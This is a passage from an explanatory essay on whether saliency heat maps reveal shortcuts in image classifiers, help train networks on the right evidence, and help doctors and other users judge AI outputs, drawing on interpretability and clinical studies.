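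The researchers then edited photographs to check what the maps suggested. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's evidence for "horse" but hardly affected the neural network. When they pasted the tag into a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier's prediction changed from "car" to "horse".

Inspecting maps one by one is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also developed Spectral Relevance Analysis, which groups similar maps automatically. It separated four strategies that the Fisher vector classifier used on the horse pictures. One relied on the horse and rider, one on hurdles and other signs of riding, and two on the tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones.

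The same analysis revealed a shortcut in the neural network. This network accepts only square images, so software pads the edges of other images, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. The network had learned to treat this border as evidence for "aeroplane", and changing the padding strongly affected its output. The researchers had already inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing the problem.

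These cases are good evidence that maps can reveal unsuspected shortcuts. They don't show how often maps do this, because nobody knows how many other shortcuts the two classifiers used.

### Shortcuts that researchers planted

Medical images contain many similar shortcuts. The review *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* reports that hospital identifiers and scanner properties influence medical imaging models. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) measured how well explanations reveal such shortcuts. They introduced shortcuts into three sets of images: hand X-rays for estimating bone age, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They altered the images of one class by adding a hospital tag or a pattern of stripes, or by blurring the background.

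They then checked that the models had learned the shortcut. They added the signal to images that a model had assigned to other classes and recorded how often the model switched to the signal's class. They called a model spurious if it switched more than 85% of the time, and normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for every signal and class.

For images with the tag, the researchers compared each map with an ideal map that marks only the tag. They measured visual similarity with SSIM, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

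| Method | Bone age, spurious model | Bone age, normal model | Dogs, spurious model | Dogs, normal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

An auditor who already suspected the tag would see it marked in the spurious model's maps, but the normal model's maps marked it too. On the dog photographs, plain gradients matched the tag slightly better for the normal model, which didn't rely on it, than for the spurious one. A mark on the tag is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut until someone removes the tag and checks whether the output changes. All four methods did badly on the blurred background, even though the researchers knew what to look for.

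An auditor who doesn't suspect the tag may only look at images without it. On such images, guided backpropagation produced similar maps for the spurious and normal bone-age models, with an SSIM of 0.75. The maps from the other three methods differed more, with SSIMs between 0.35 and 0.39, which the researchers consider weak similarity by their own rule of thumb. That difference would be little help in practice, because an auditor rarely has a normal model for comparison and no map can mark a tag that isn't in the image.

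Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half the participants had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers warned only one of two groups about possible spurious signals. Some participants saw only the model's predictions, while others also saw SmoothGrad maps, the most influential training images, or scores from TCAV, a method that measures how much the output depends on a concept the user has chosen. The table gives the median ratings.

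| Participants saw | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The maps seem to have made people a little more doubtful about the spurious model, but not enough to reject it (the median was 3). The only group that rejected it had received a warning and saw TCAV scores for the suspicious concept. For maps, Adebayo and colleagues recommend choosing images that contain the suspected signal and explaining the class associated with it. An auditor can do this only after suspecting a particular signal.

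*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic, arguing that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. It proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on this task.

The horse audit probably succeeded partly because the ordinary test images already contained the tag and the researchers could look for patterns across many maps. Adebayo and colleagues also didn't test layer-wise relevance propagation, the method used in that audit.

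### Adding the map to the training loss

Once developers know that a model uses the wrong region, they can try to train it not to. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, did this by adding a penalty to the loss:

$$L = \underbrace{-\sum_{n}\sum_{k} y_{nk}\log p_{nk}}_{\text{right answers}} \;+\; \underbrace{\lambda \sum_{n}\sum_{d}\left(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log p_{nk}\right)^{2}}_{\text{right reasons}}.$$

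The first part is the usual classification loss. For image $n$, $y_{nk}$ is 1 if class $k$ is correct and 0 otherwise, and $p_{nk}$ is the network's probability for that class. In the second part, $x_{nd}$ is the value of pixel $d$, and $A_{nd}$ is 1 if a person has marked that pixel as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The penalty therefore grows when small changes to irrelevant pixels would alter the network's probabilities. The number $\lambda$ sets its strength. (The full loss also includes a standard term that keeps the network's weights small.)

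The penalty discourages large gradients off the object but doesn't reward large gradients on it, since a network that is confident of its answer can have small gradients even on relevant pixels.

Ross and colleagues tested the loss on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. In the training images, the shade of the square depended on the digit, while in the test images it was random. An ordinary network reached 99.6% accuracy in training but only 55% on the test. The same design reached 96% on digits without squares, and marking the squares as irrelevant brought test accuracy back to that level. The evidence that the network stopped relying on the squares is convincing because it comes from accuracy on images where the squares were useless, not from the maps.

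They also tried a version for developers who don't know which region is wrong. It trains one network, marks the pixels where that network's gradients are largest as irrelevant, and trains another network that is penalised for relying on those pixels. On the digits, the second network already reached normal accuracy, although no one had marked the squares as irrelevant. An expert still has to decide which of the resulting networks bases its predictions on better evidence.

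Ross and colleagues say their method assumes that if explanations describe a model's behaviour faithfully, constraining them should change the behaviour too. Gradients describe the effect of small changes, but a model can respond to a large change without responding to a small one. Suppose a corner patch always has a brightness $b$ of either 0 or 1, and adds $10(3b^2 - 2b^3)$ points to the score for "train". The gradient is $60b(1-b)$, which is 0 at both values, so the penalty is zero and the map is blank on the patch. Yet changing the patch from 0 to 1 raises the score by 10 points. Training can therefore optimise a map without changing what the model relies on.

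### Better maps and better generalisation

If a loss moves maps onto the right region because the network has stopped using a shortcut, the network should also do better on images where the shortcut fails. *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) tested whether the two improvements occur together.

In their first, artificial task, a network had to distinguish images with one cross from images with two. In the training images, the position of a small box, in the bottom left or bottom right corner, also indicated the answer. The researchers swapped the corners in the test images. An ordinary network learned to use the box and had a test AUC of 0, meaning it ranked every pair of one-cross and two-cross images the wrong way round. (An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.) Several losses that discouraged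 the network from using the background improved both the AUC and the maps. Across all training runs, networks whose maps overlapped more with the crosses tended to have a higher AUC.

The researchers then tested networks on two chest X-ray tasks. The first was to detect enlarged hearts in images from two collections. In training, 90% of the patients with the condition came from one collection, and in testing 90% came from the other. The second was to detect pneumonia, and the direction from which the X-ray was taken was misleading in the same way.

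The table compares ordinary training with four alternatives. The first scrambles the pixels outside the relevant region during training. ActDiff shows the network both the normal and the scrambled image and penalises differences between its internal responses. GradMask and Ross and colleagues' loss both penalise gradients outside the region. The IoU figures measure how well integrated-gradients maps overlap the region that experts considered relevant. For the heart task, that region was just a circle that excluded the edges of the X-ray.

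| Training | Heart, AUC | Heart, IoU | Pneumonia, AUC | Pneumonia, IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Scrambled background | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| Ross and colleagues' loss | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

On hearts, ActDiff improved the maps far more than scrambling the background did, but not the AUC. The AUCs of the three best methods there differ by no more than the variation between training runs. On pneumonia, ActDiff had the highest AUC but the lowest IoU. Across all runs on the X-rays, Viviano and colleagues found no positive link between overlap and AUC.

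The cause of poor generalisation may not be confined to one part of the image. Suppose X-rays from two hospitals differ in contrast, both over the heart and at the edges. A network can then recognise the hospital from the contrast of the heart, and its map will fall on the heart. Neither the map nor a penalty for relying on the edges would reveal the problem.

The penalties can also hurt performance. When the misleading correlation between hospital and disease was removed, ActDiff had an AUC of 0.63 on the heart task, compared with 0.93 for the ordinary network and 0.94 for GradMask.

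Viviano and colleagues caution that they used small datasets with large differences between training and test data, so other settings might show a stronger link. Their maps also came from methods without a guarantee for these networks, so part of the mismatch may come from the maps rather than the networks.

### More of the map on the tumour

Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, measured location and faithfulness separately. They used 3,064 brain scans from 233 patients with three types of tumour. Radiologists had outlined the tumours. They trained a ResNet-50 to recognise the tumour type, once with the ordinary loss and once with a Contrastive Grad-CAM Consistency loss added.

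The added loss compares Grad-CAM maps with each other and doesn't use the tumour outlines. During training, the researchers make one map for a scan and another for a randomly cropped and sometimes mirrored copy of it. Cropping and mirroring the first map in the same way should make it match the second. The loss rewards this match and penalises similarity to the maps of other scans.

The researchers divided the patients into five groups and tested on each group in turn. The table gives the averages. IROF, the last measure, is similar to the deletion test but removes whole regions of the image instead of single pixels.

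| Measure | Ordinary loss | Added loss |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.6% | 94.9% |
| Pointing game | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Mass share on the tumour | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| IROF (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The added loss put more of the map on the tumour for all three tumour types. Of the three faithfulness measures, insertion improved, deletion got worse and IROF stayed the same. Akter and colleagues conclude that better localisation should not count as a general improvement in faithfulness. The changes in insertion and deletion are no larger than the variation between groups of patients, and the researchers trained with only one random seed, so the three measures may show no clear change.

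That would not be surprising, because Grad-CAM is already exact for the grid cells of a standard ResNet-50. Both networks' maps could therefore be equally faithful while one network draws more of its evidence from cells on the tumour.

The results for pituitary tumours show that a network can classify scans accurately while localising poorly. The ordinary network classified 94.9% of these scans correctly, but the map's peak fell on the tumour in only 7.1% of them, and the tumour received 3.2% of the map's mass. With the added loss, accuracy was 94.3%, the pointing score 12.7% and the mass share 5.1%.

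The network may well have recognised these tumours from something other than the tumour itself. Earlier work on the same dataset showed that the tumour type can be predicted from information outside the tumour, such as the anatomy visible in the chosen slice. But the maps can't show whether the network used such information, because the evidence in a grid cell next to the tumour may have come from the tumour, so Akter and colleagues don't claim that it did.

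The deletion and insertion scores don't establish whether the networks rely on the tumour either. With the ordinary loss, pituitary tumours had the best deletion score of the three types, 0.07, but the worst insertion score, 0.43. Meningiomas had the worst deletion score, 0.69, and the best insertion score, 0.96. The most likely explanation is that the network tends to predict meningioma for damaged scans. The probability of "pituitary" would then fall quickly whichever pixels the test removed first, and recover slowly whichever it restored first. Covering only the tumour and comparing how much each network's score falls would test reliance more directly, though the fill value could affect that result too.

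### Rewarding overlap in a vision-language model

In *Saliency-R1*, Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to a model that answers questions about images. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 8,080 questions, each with a human-drawn box around the part of the image that mattered. The model wrote eight answers to each question, and training made the answers with higher rewards more likely. The reward had separate parts for a correct answer, the required format and the share of the map's mass inside the box. The map traced how image patches contributed to the answer through the model's written reasoning.

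| Model | Mass share in the box | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 19.3% | 24.5% |
| Trained without the overlap reward | 25.3% | 32.6% |
| Saliency-R1 | 30.1% | 38.6% |

More than half of the improvement over the original model occurred without the overlap reward. The reward does seem to have helped the model answer questions, since average accuracy on nine benchmarks was 1.5 points higher with it than without it. A version trained on the overlap reward alone was only 0.6 points less accurate than the full model.

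Gong and colleagues treat a high mass share as a sign of faithful reasoning, which assumes that the maps describe the model correctly. In deletion and insertion tests, their map method did about as well as the best existing methods or better. But they ran these tests on a 3B version of Qwen2.5-VL before any training had rewarded it for producing maps of a particular kind. Such training may make the maps less faithful.

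They therefore also tested reliance directly, by adding noise to either the foreground or the background of the images and measuring how much accuracy fell. The columns of the published table seem to be in the wrong order, because as labelled, stronger noise lowers accuracy less than weaker noise does. The following figures assume the most plausible order.

| Noise | Fall in accuracy, original model | Fall in accuracy, Saliency-R1 |
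|---|---|---|
| Foreground, weaker | 10.0 points | 16.4 points |
| Foreground, stronger | 20.3 points | 25.5 points |
| Background, weaker | 6.9 points | 8.0 points |
| Background, stronger | 15.4 points | 15.4 points |

Saliency-R1 lost more accuracy than the original model when the noise was in the foreground, which suggests that it relies more on that region. Gong and colleagues also claim that it lost less accuracy when the noise was in the background, but the figures don't support this, whichever order they are read in. Saliency-R1 therefore doesn't seem to rely less on the background than the original model does.

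The test also can't show that the overlap reward caused the change, because it compares Saliency-R1 only with the original model. Ordinary training on the same questions might have had a similar effect, as it did on much of the pointing score. Repeating the noise test on the model trained without the overlap reward would separate the effect of the reward from that of ordinary training.

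## Heat maps in front of doctors and other users

A doctor who reads scans with an AI system may want to know where the lesion is, or why the system predicted cancer. A heat map can look like an answer to either question.

Doctors can need different maps for the same patient. Suppose a patient has a small nodule in the left lung and an old scar in the right lung, and the system gives a high cancer score because of the scar. A doctor planning a biopsy needs a map that marks the nodule, but a doctor deciding whether to believe the score needs one that marks the scar, because they can recognise it as old and harmless.

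### What a supplier would have to show

A supplier who sells heat maps for locating lesions should test them against outlines drawn by radiologists, on scans from hospitals that didn't provide the training data. The test should also include a detector trained on such outlines, which might locate lesions better, and a fixed map of where lesions usually occur. The fixed map is the same for every patient, so heat maps that do no better than it add nothing useful for locating lesions.

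Heat maps need to be tested separately on healthy patients because software usually rescales each map so that its highest value is 1. If the largest contribution to the cancer score is 5 points in one patient and 0.05 points in a healthy one, both maps show an equally red spot. A doctor looking for a lesion would examine healthy tissue in the second patient.

A supplier who sells maps as explanations of a system's scores should test them by editing the scans and measuring how the score changes. In the example above, editing out the scar should lower the score a lot, and editing out the nodule should hardly change it. The map should therefore highlight the scar much more than the nodule. Radiologists' outlines of the nodule can't show which of the two the system relies on, because the outlines would be the same either way.

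### Finding disease on chest X-rays

*Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) tested eight attribution methods on two public collections of chest X-rays, one with outlines of pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall) and one with boxes around areas of pneumonia. The researchers trained classifiers to detect each condition and scored the maps by the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure much like Choe and colleagues' pixel average precision.

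They compared the maps with networks trained to locate the disease directly, a U-Net for pneumothorax and a RetinaNet for pneumonia. They also averaged all the outlines or boxes from the training and validation images into a single map and used it for every patient.

| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |
| XRAI (best attribution method) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
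| Average of other patients' outlines or boxes | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Smooth integrated gradients (worst attribution method) | 0.024 | 0.160 |

XRAI, which scores whole segments of the image instead of single pixels, was the only method that did significantly better than the average map. On pneumothorax, Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM were statistically indistinguishable from the average map, and the other four methods were worse. On pneumonia, the average map did better than all seven of these methods.

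The average map scores well for the same reason as the centred blob does in Choe and colleagues' benchmark. Lungs are in roughly the same place on every chest X-ray, so a map can score well without any information about the patient. Such a map would be useless to a doctor, who already knows where the lungs are.

Maps from SmoothGrad and smooth integrated gradients located pneumonia better when the network had random weights than when it was trained. XRAI's scores on pneumothorax varied widely, with an average of 0.224 and a spread of 0.240, so its maps were probably good for some patients and nearly useless for others. This kind of per-image score can't be computed for a healthy X-ray, which has no diseased pixels to find, so it doesn't measure false alarms.

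A 2022 study led by Pranav Rajpurkar, Matthew Lungren and Adriel Saporta compared heat maps with human performance. According to Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform*, the researchers tested seven methods on ten conditions, including lung lesions, fluid in the lungs and enlarged heart structures. Ridley reports in *Solving the 'black box'* that every method consistently did worse than radiologists, and that the researchers consider the maps not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions.

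Both studies are good evidence against using these maps to locate disease, but they are much weaker evidence on whether the maps explain the classifiers. Harvard Medical School describes heat maps as highlighting the areas that influenced a model's interpretation. Comparing a map with an expert's outline doesn't test that, because the network may have relied on something other than the disease, as may have happened with the pituitary tumours in Akter and colleagues' brain scans.

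### The best locator fails the randomisation test

Arun and colleagues judged the methods by three more criteria. One was a randomisation test, in which they used SSIM to compare each method's maps before and after randomising the model's weights. A method passed if these maps were no more similar to each other than its maps of two randomly chosen X-rays.

XRAI failed on both collections, probably because it takes its segments from the X-ray itself, so the shapes in the map stay the same whatever the network has learned. Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM passed on both. But Adebayo and colleagues had found that maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed when the network's weights were random, so whether a method passes seems to depend on the images and on how researchers measure similarity.

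The remaining criteria were repeatability, the similarity of maps from two networks of the same type trained from different random starting points, and reproducibility, the similarity of maps from two different types of network. XRAI did best on both. Its repeatability was 0.64 on pneumothorax and 0.84 on pneumonia, while SmoothGrad's was 0.18 and 0.27.

Repeatability is clearly desirable in a map that locates disease, because the disease doesn't move when a hospital updates its software. Repeatability is a doubtful requirement for an explanation, because two equally accurate networks may use different evidence. Arun and colleagues acknowledge that interpretations need not be the same across models, but they still consider some robustness ideal.

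No method met all four criteria, so the researchers advise caution about using any of them in medicine. But no single use requires all four. XRAI would be the best choice for someone who had to find pneumonia with one of these eight methods. Its failure on the randomisation test wouldn't matter for that purpose, but it should concern anyone who wants to know why the classifier detected pneumonia. For finding disease, Arun and colleagues recommend a detection or segmentation network instead of any of the eight, and their results support this.

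### Highlights at the edge of the scan

A map that misses the lesion can help someone who is checking the system, as did the maps that exposed the source tag on the horse pictures. Suppose developers collect X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one hospital and of other patients from another, and the two hospitals put different lettering in the corner of the image. A network can then classify every image correctly from the lettering alone, and a faithful map marks the corner.

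A doctor looking for signs of infection would consider that map a failure, but it would show the developers that the network would classify every patient at a third hospital as free of COVID-19 if that hospital used the second hospital's lettering.

In *Seeing Isn't Always Believing*, Panboonyuen (2026) describes a possible case of this kind. He trained five networks to sort slices of lung CT scans into normal, benign and malignant, using 1,190 slices from 110 patients. The networks' accuracy ranged from 83% to 89%. He then made Grad-CAM maps for ten slices.

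The maps differed a lot between networks. For malignant slices, the vision transformer's maps marked the lesions precisely. The two ResNets' maps were diffuse, and EfficientNet-B0's marked some lesions and missed others. DenseNet-161's maps often marked the edges of the image, although its accuracy of 88% was second only to the transformer's 89%.

Panboonyuen suggests that DenseNet-161 may have learned a shortcut from edges or background artefacts. This is plausible, but grid cells near the edge also receive information from tissue further in. A better test would be to crop or replace the edges and check whether the predictions change, but the paper doesn't report doing this.

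The paper defines numerical measures of localisation, faithfulness and consistency but gives no results for them, so its conclusions about the maps rest on ten slices. The localisation measure is the share of the tumour that the map covers, so a map covering the whole slice would get a perfect score. The faithfulness measure is how much the network's score drops when the highlighted pixels are darkened. On a typical CT image, tumours are light and air is black, so darkening a tumour makes it look more like healthy lung. Darkening healthy lung would change little, even if the network relied on it.

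The abstract also appears to contradict the results. It states that Grad-CAM's "interpretive fidelity" is much worse for vision transformers, while the results praise the transformer's maps for their precision. Both statements could be true, because a map can mark a lesion precisely even if the network based its prediction on something else. But the paper reports no measurements of faithfulness to support the abstract's claim.

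One of the transformer's maps marks the background of a normal slice, which Panboonyuen counts as an error. A normal slice contains no lesion, so there is no correct location to mark. It's also unclear what an explanation of "normal" should mark, since the evidence may be that no part of the lung looks diseased.

### Learning a network's rule from its maps

These studies compare maps with lesions or with networks, so they don't show what a person learns from looking at a map. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 1,150 people recruited online. In each of three rounds, participants saw five images with a network's answers and then predicted its answers for seven new images.

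Some participants saw an attribution map beside each training image. Nobody saw maps during the tests, because a map could have revealed the answer. A control group saw maps that were made without the network and showed the conspicuous parts of each image.

There were three tasks:

- The network in one task distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. Half of the images shown were ones it had got wrong, so knowing the animals wasn't enough.
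- Another task used leaves from two plant families that can't be told apart by shape.
- The last task used kit foxes and red foxes, which the network often confused.

The table shows people's accuracy in predicting the network's answers, divided by the accuracy of people who saw no maps. A score of 1 means the maps made no difference.

| Maps shown in training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
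|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Plain gradients | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Conspicuous regions (control) | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Grad-CAM raised average accuracy from 62% to 82% on images of huskies and wolves. Occlusion and SmoothGrad also helped significantly. The network classified the images by their background, so a useful map had to draw attention away from the animal. Such a map would have scored poorly on a test of finding the animal.

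On the leaves, only SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and plain gradients helped significantly. On the foxes, no method did.

To check whether faithfulness could explain these differences, Colin and colleagues compared each method's usefulness with its score on the deletion test. The relationship was weak and may even have been negative. This doesn't mean unfaithful maps are just as good, since the control maps, which were unrelated to the network, gave no significant benefit on any task. The deletion test measures only one kind of dependence, and six methods are a small sample, but the result suggests that a developer can't use deletion scores to choose the most helpful method.

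Their preferred explanation for the failure on foxes is the problem Rudin described, that a map shows where to look but not what the network responded to there. Across the three tasks, maps were less useful when the regions they highlighted looked alike in both classes.

This could be a serious limitation in medicine. A benign nodule and a malignant one may look very similar, and a map that marks the nodule in both cases wouldn't show why the network called only one of them cancer. The participants weren't doctors, though, and a radiologist might notice differences that an untrained viewer would miss.

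### Correct maps and wrong advice

Colin and colleagues asked people to predict a network's answer, but a doctor usually has to decide whether the answer is right. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) tested this kind of decision in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*. Participants saw a photograph, the AI's answer and a heat map, and judged whether the answer was correct.

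On ordinary ImageNet photographs, maps were no more effective than showing people the most similar images from the training set. On the harder task of identifying dog breeds, people with maps did worse than the AI alone.

This last result is only weak evidence against maps. Suppose the AI is right about 80 of 100 dogs. If a person rejects 10 of its correct answers and catches 5 of its 20 mistakes, the team makes 75 correct decisions, which is worse than the AI alone. But the person might have made the same mistakes without a map. To measure the effect of the map, researchers need to compare people who see it with people who see only the AI's answer.

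Nguyen and colleagues also found that automatic scores for attribution maps correlated poorly with how well people and the AI performed together. Colin and colleagues cite earlier work that reached the same conclusion about scores based on human annotations. A high score for finding objects is therefore a poor reason to expect a method to help people judge an AI's answers.

Even a correct explanation can do harm. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a user study of textual and visual explanations, found that explanations improved people's performance when the explanation and the AI's advice were both right or both wrong. People did worse when the advice was right but the explanation contained many errors, and when the advice was wrong but the explanation was correct, the explanation misled them into agreeing with the AI.

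A system might predict cancer for 100 patients whose scans show a nodule and be right about 80 of them, while the other 20 have benign nodules. If the map marks the nodule in all 100 patients, its location is correct every time. The map may also be faithful every time, because the network may have misclassified the 20 benign nodules based on their appearance. But the chance that a patient has cancer is still 80% after the doctor sees the map. A doctor who treats a well-placed highlight as confirmation would become more confident without learning anything about the diagnosis.

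The map can still help if the doctor uses it to find the nodule and then judges the shape and texture for themselves. The new information then comes from the doctor's examination.

### When a map looks right

People have to decide whether a map matches an object before they can draw any conclusion from the match. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023) studied this judgement in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* by showing people images with Grad-CAM maps and asking whether each map was well aligned with an object in the image.

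People more readily accepted maps that extended beyond the object than maps that covered too little of it. They were also more likely to accept maps whose values were nearly all high or low. They responded differently to heat maps and contour lines than to plain masks.

Suppose a network recognises a tumour from the irregular border on one side. An accurate map would highlight only that side, and a viewer may reject it as incomplete. The viewer would probably prefer a map that covers the whole tumour and some healthy tissue. A supplier could therefore make its maps more acceptable by enlarging the highlights or changing how the software draws them, without changing the network.

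Zhao, Li and Berger describe how a heat map could mislead a viewer about a model. If the map covers a beagle well, the viewer may expect the model to answer "beagle" when it answers "grass".

### Trust is a poor measure of either use

Many studies of explanations in medicine measure how much doctors say they trust the system. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, a systematic review, covers seven such studies of medical imaging. In four, explanations were associated with significantly higher trust; two found little or no effect, and one was inconclusive. In one of the studies, which used highlighted areas of pathology images as explanations, 70% of the physicians agreed that the explanations had increased their trust.

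Higher trust is good only if the system is trustworthy. The judge in Jacovi and Goldberg's example would also trust a plausible explanation that was wrong. Arun and colleagues mention a study in which eye specialists rated guided backpropagation highly as an explanation, although the method can produce convincing outlines that have little to do with the network's answer.

Doctors seem to trust an AI more when its reasons match their own, but perhaps not by much. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* found a correlation of only 0.087 between clinicians' trust and the overlap between their reasons and the AI's, in cases where both had given the same diagnosis. The reasons were named features of the skin lesion, so the result may not apply to heat maps.

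Researchers who want to know whether a map helps doctors should measure the doctors' decisions. They should include enough cases where the system is wrong, because a map that simply makes doctors agree with the system will look helpful whenever the system is right.

### A pointer for the doctor or a reason from the system

The case for explanations in the clinic is strongest when a doctor can check the result by looking at the scan. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024), radiologists decided whether each of 50 chest X-rays showed at least one lung lesion. Some received advice from an AI system without explanations, and others received the advice with explanations. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on X-rays with lesions and on those without, was 79.1% without explanations and 83.8% with them. The 95%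 confidence interval for the improvement was about 1 to 8 percentage points.

The radiologists' disease detection rate was 90.4% in both groups. If this means they recognised 90.4% of the X-rays with lesions, the improvement must have come from the healthy X-rays. The share of healthy X-rays they correctly cleared would have risen from about 68% to 77%.

We would expect this pattern if explanations helped radiologists check and dismiss false alarms. When a system outputs only "lesion", the radiologist has to search the whole X-ray before rejecting the advice, but if it also marks a spot, the radiologist can look there and see, for example, a blood vessel crossing a rib. The mark doesn't have to be faithful to help in this way. A separate detector that marked the same spot would be just as useful, even if it had played no part in the system's output.

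Critics of heat maps in medicine mostly object to using them to explain predictions. A map doesn't show which feature of a highlighted patch the network responded to, so a doctor is likely to assume it was the one they would have used themselves. These critics argue that doctors should rely on careful testing of the system across many patients rather than on an explanation of one result.

Both positions are reasonable, and the evidence for one does little to refute the other. The radiologists became more accurate, but that doesn't show that they understood why the system gave its advice. The objection that a highlighted patch doesn't show the system's reason doesn't matter to a radiologist who only wants to know which patch to examine, but it would matter to one who accepted the advice because the highlight looked sensible.

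Interviews with radiologists in *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* show that these needs can arise in a single task. TNM staging describes the size of a tumour and whether the cancer has spread to lymph nodes or other organs. One type of explanation let the radiologists verify individual lesions and find local errors, but it didn't let them evaluate the system's logic for choosing a stage. The radiologists most trusted the type that followed clinical reasoning more closely, but it took more mental effort to use.

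A system could show the two kinds of information separately. For the patient with a nodule and a scar, a detector could outline the nodule for the doctor to examine. The system could then report that its cancer score was 0.90, and that the score stayed at 0.88 when software replaced the nodule with healthy tissue but fell to 0.20 when software replaced the scar. The doctor would know where to take a biopsy, and that the score gave little reason to take one because it depended mostly on the scar.
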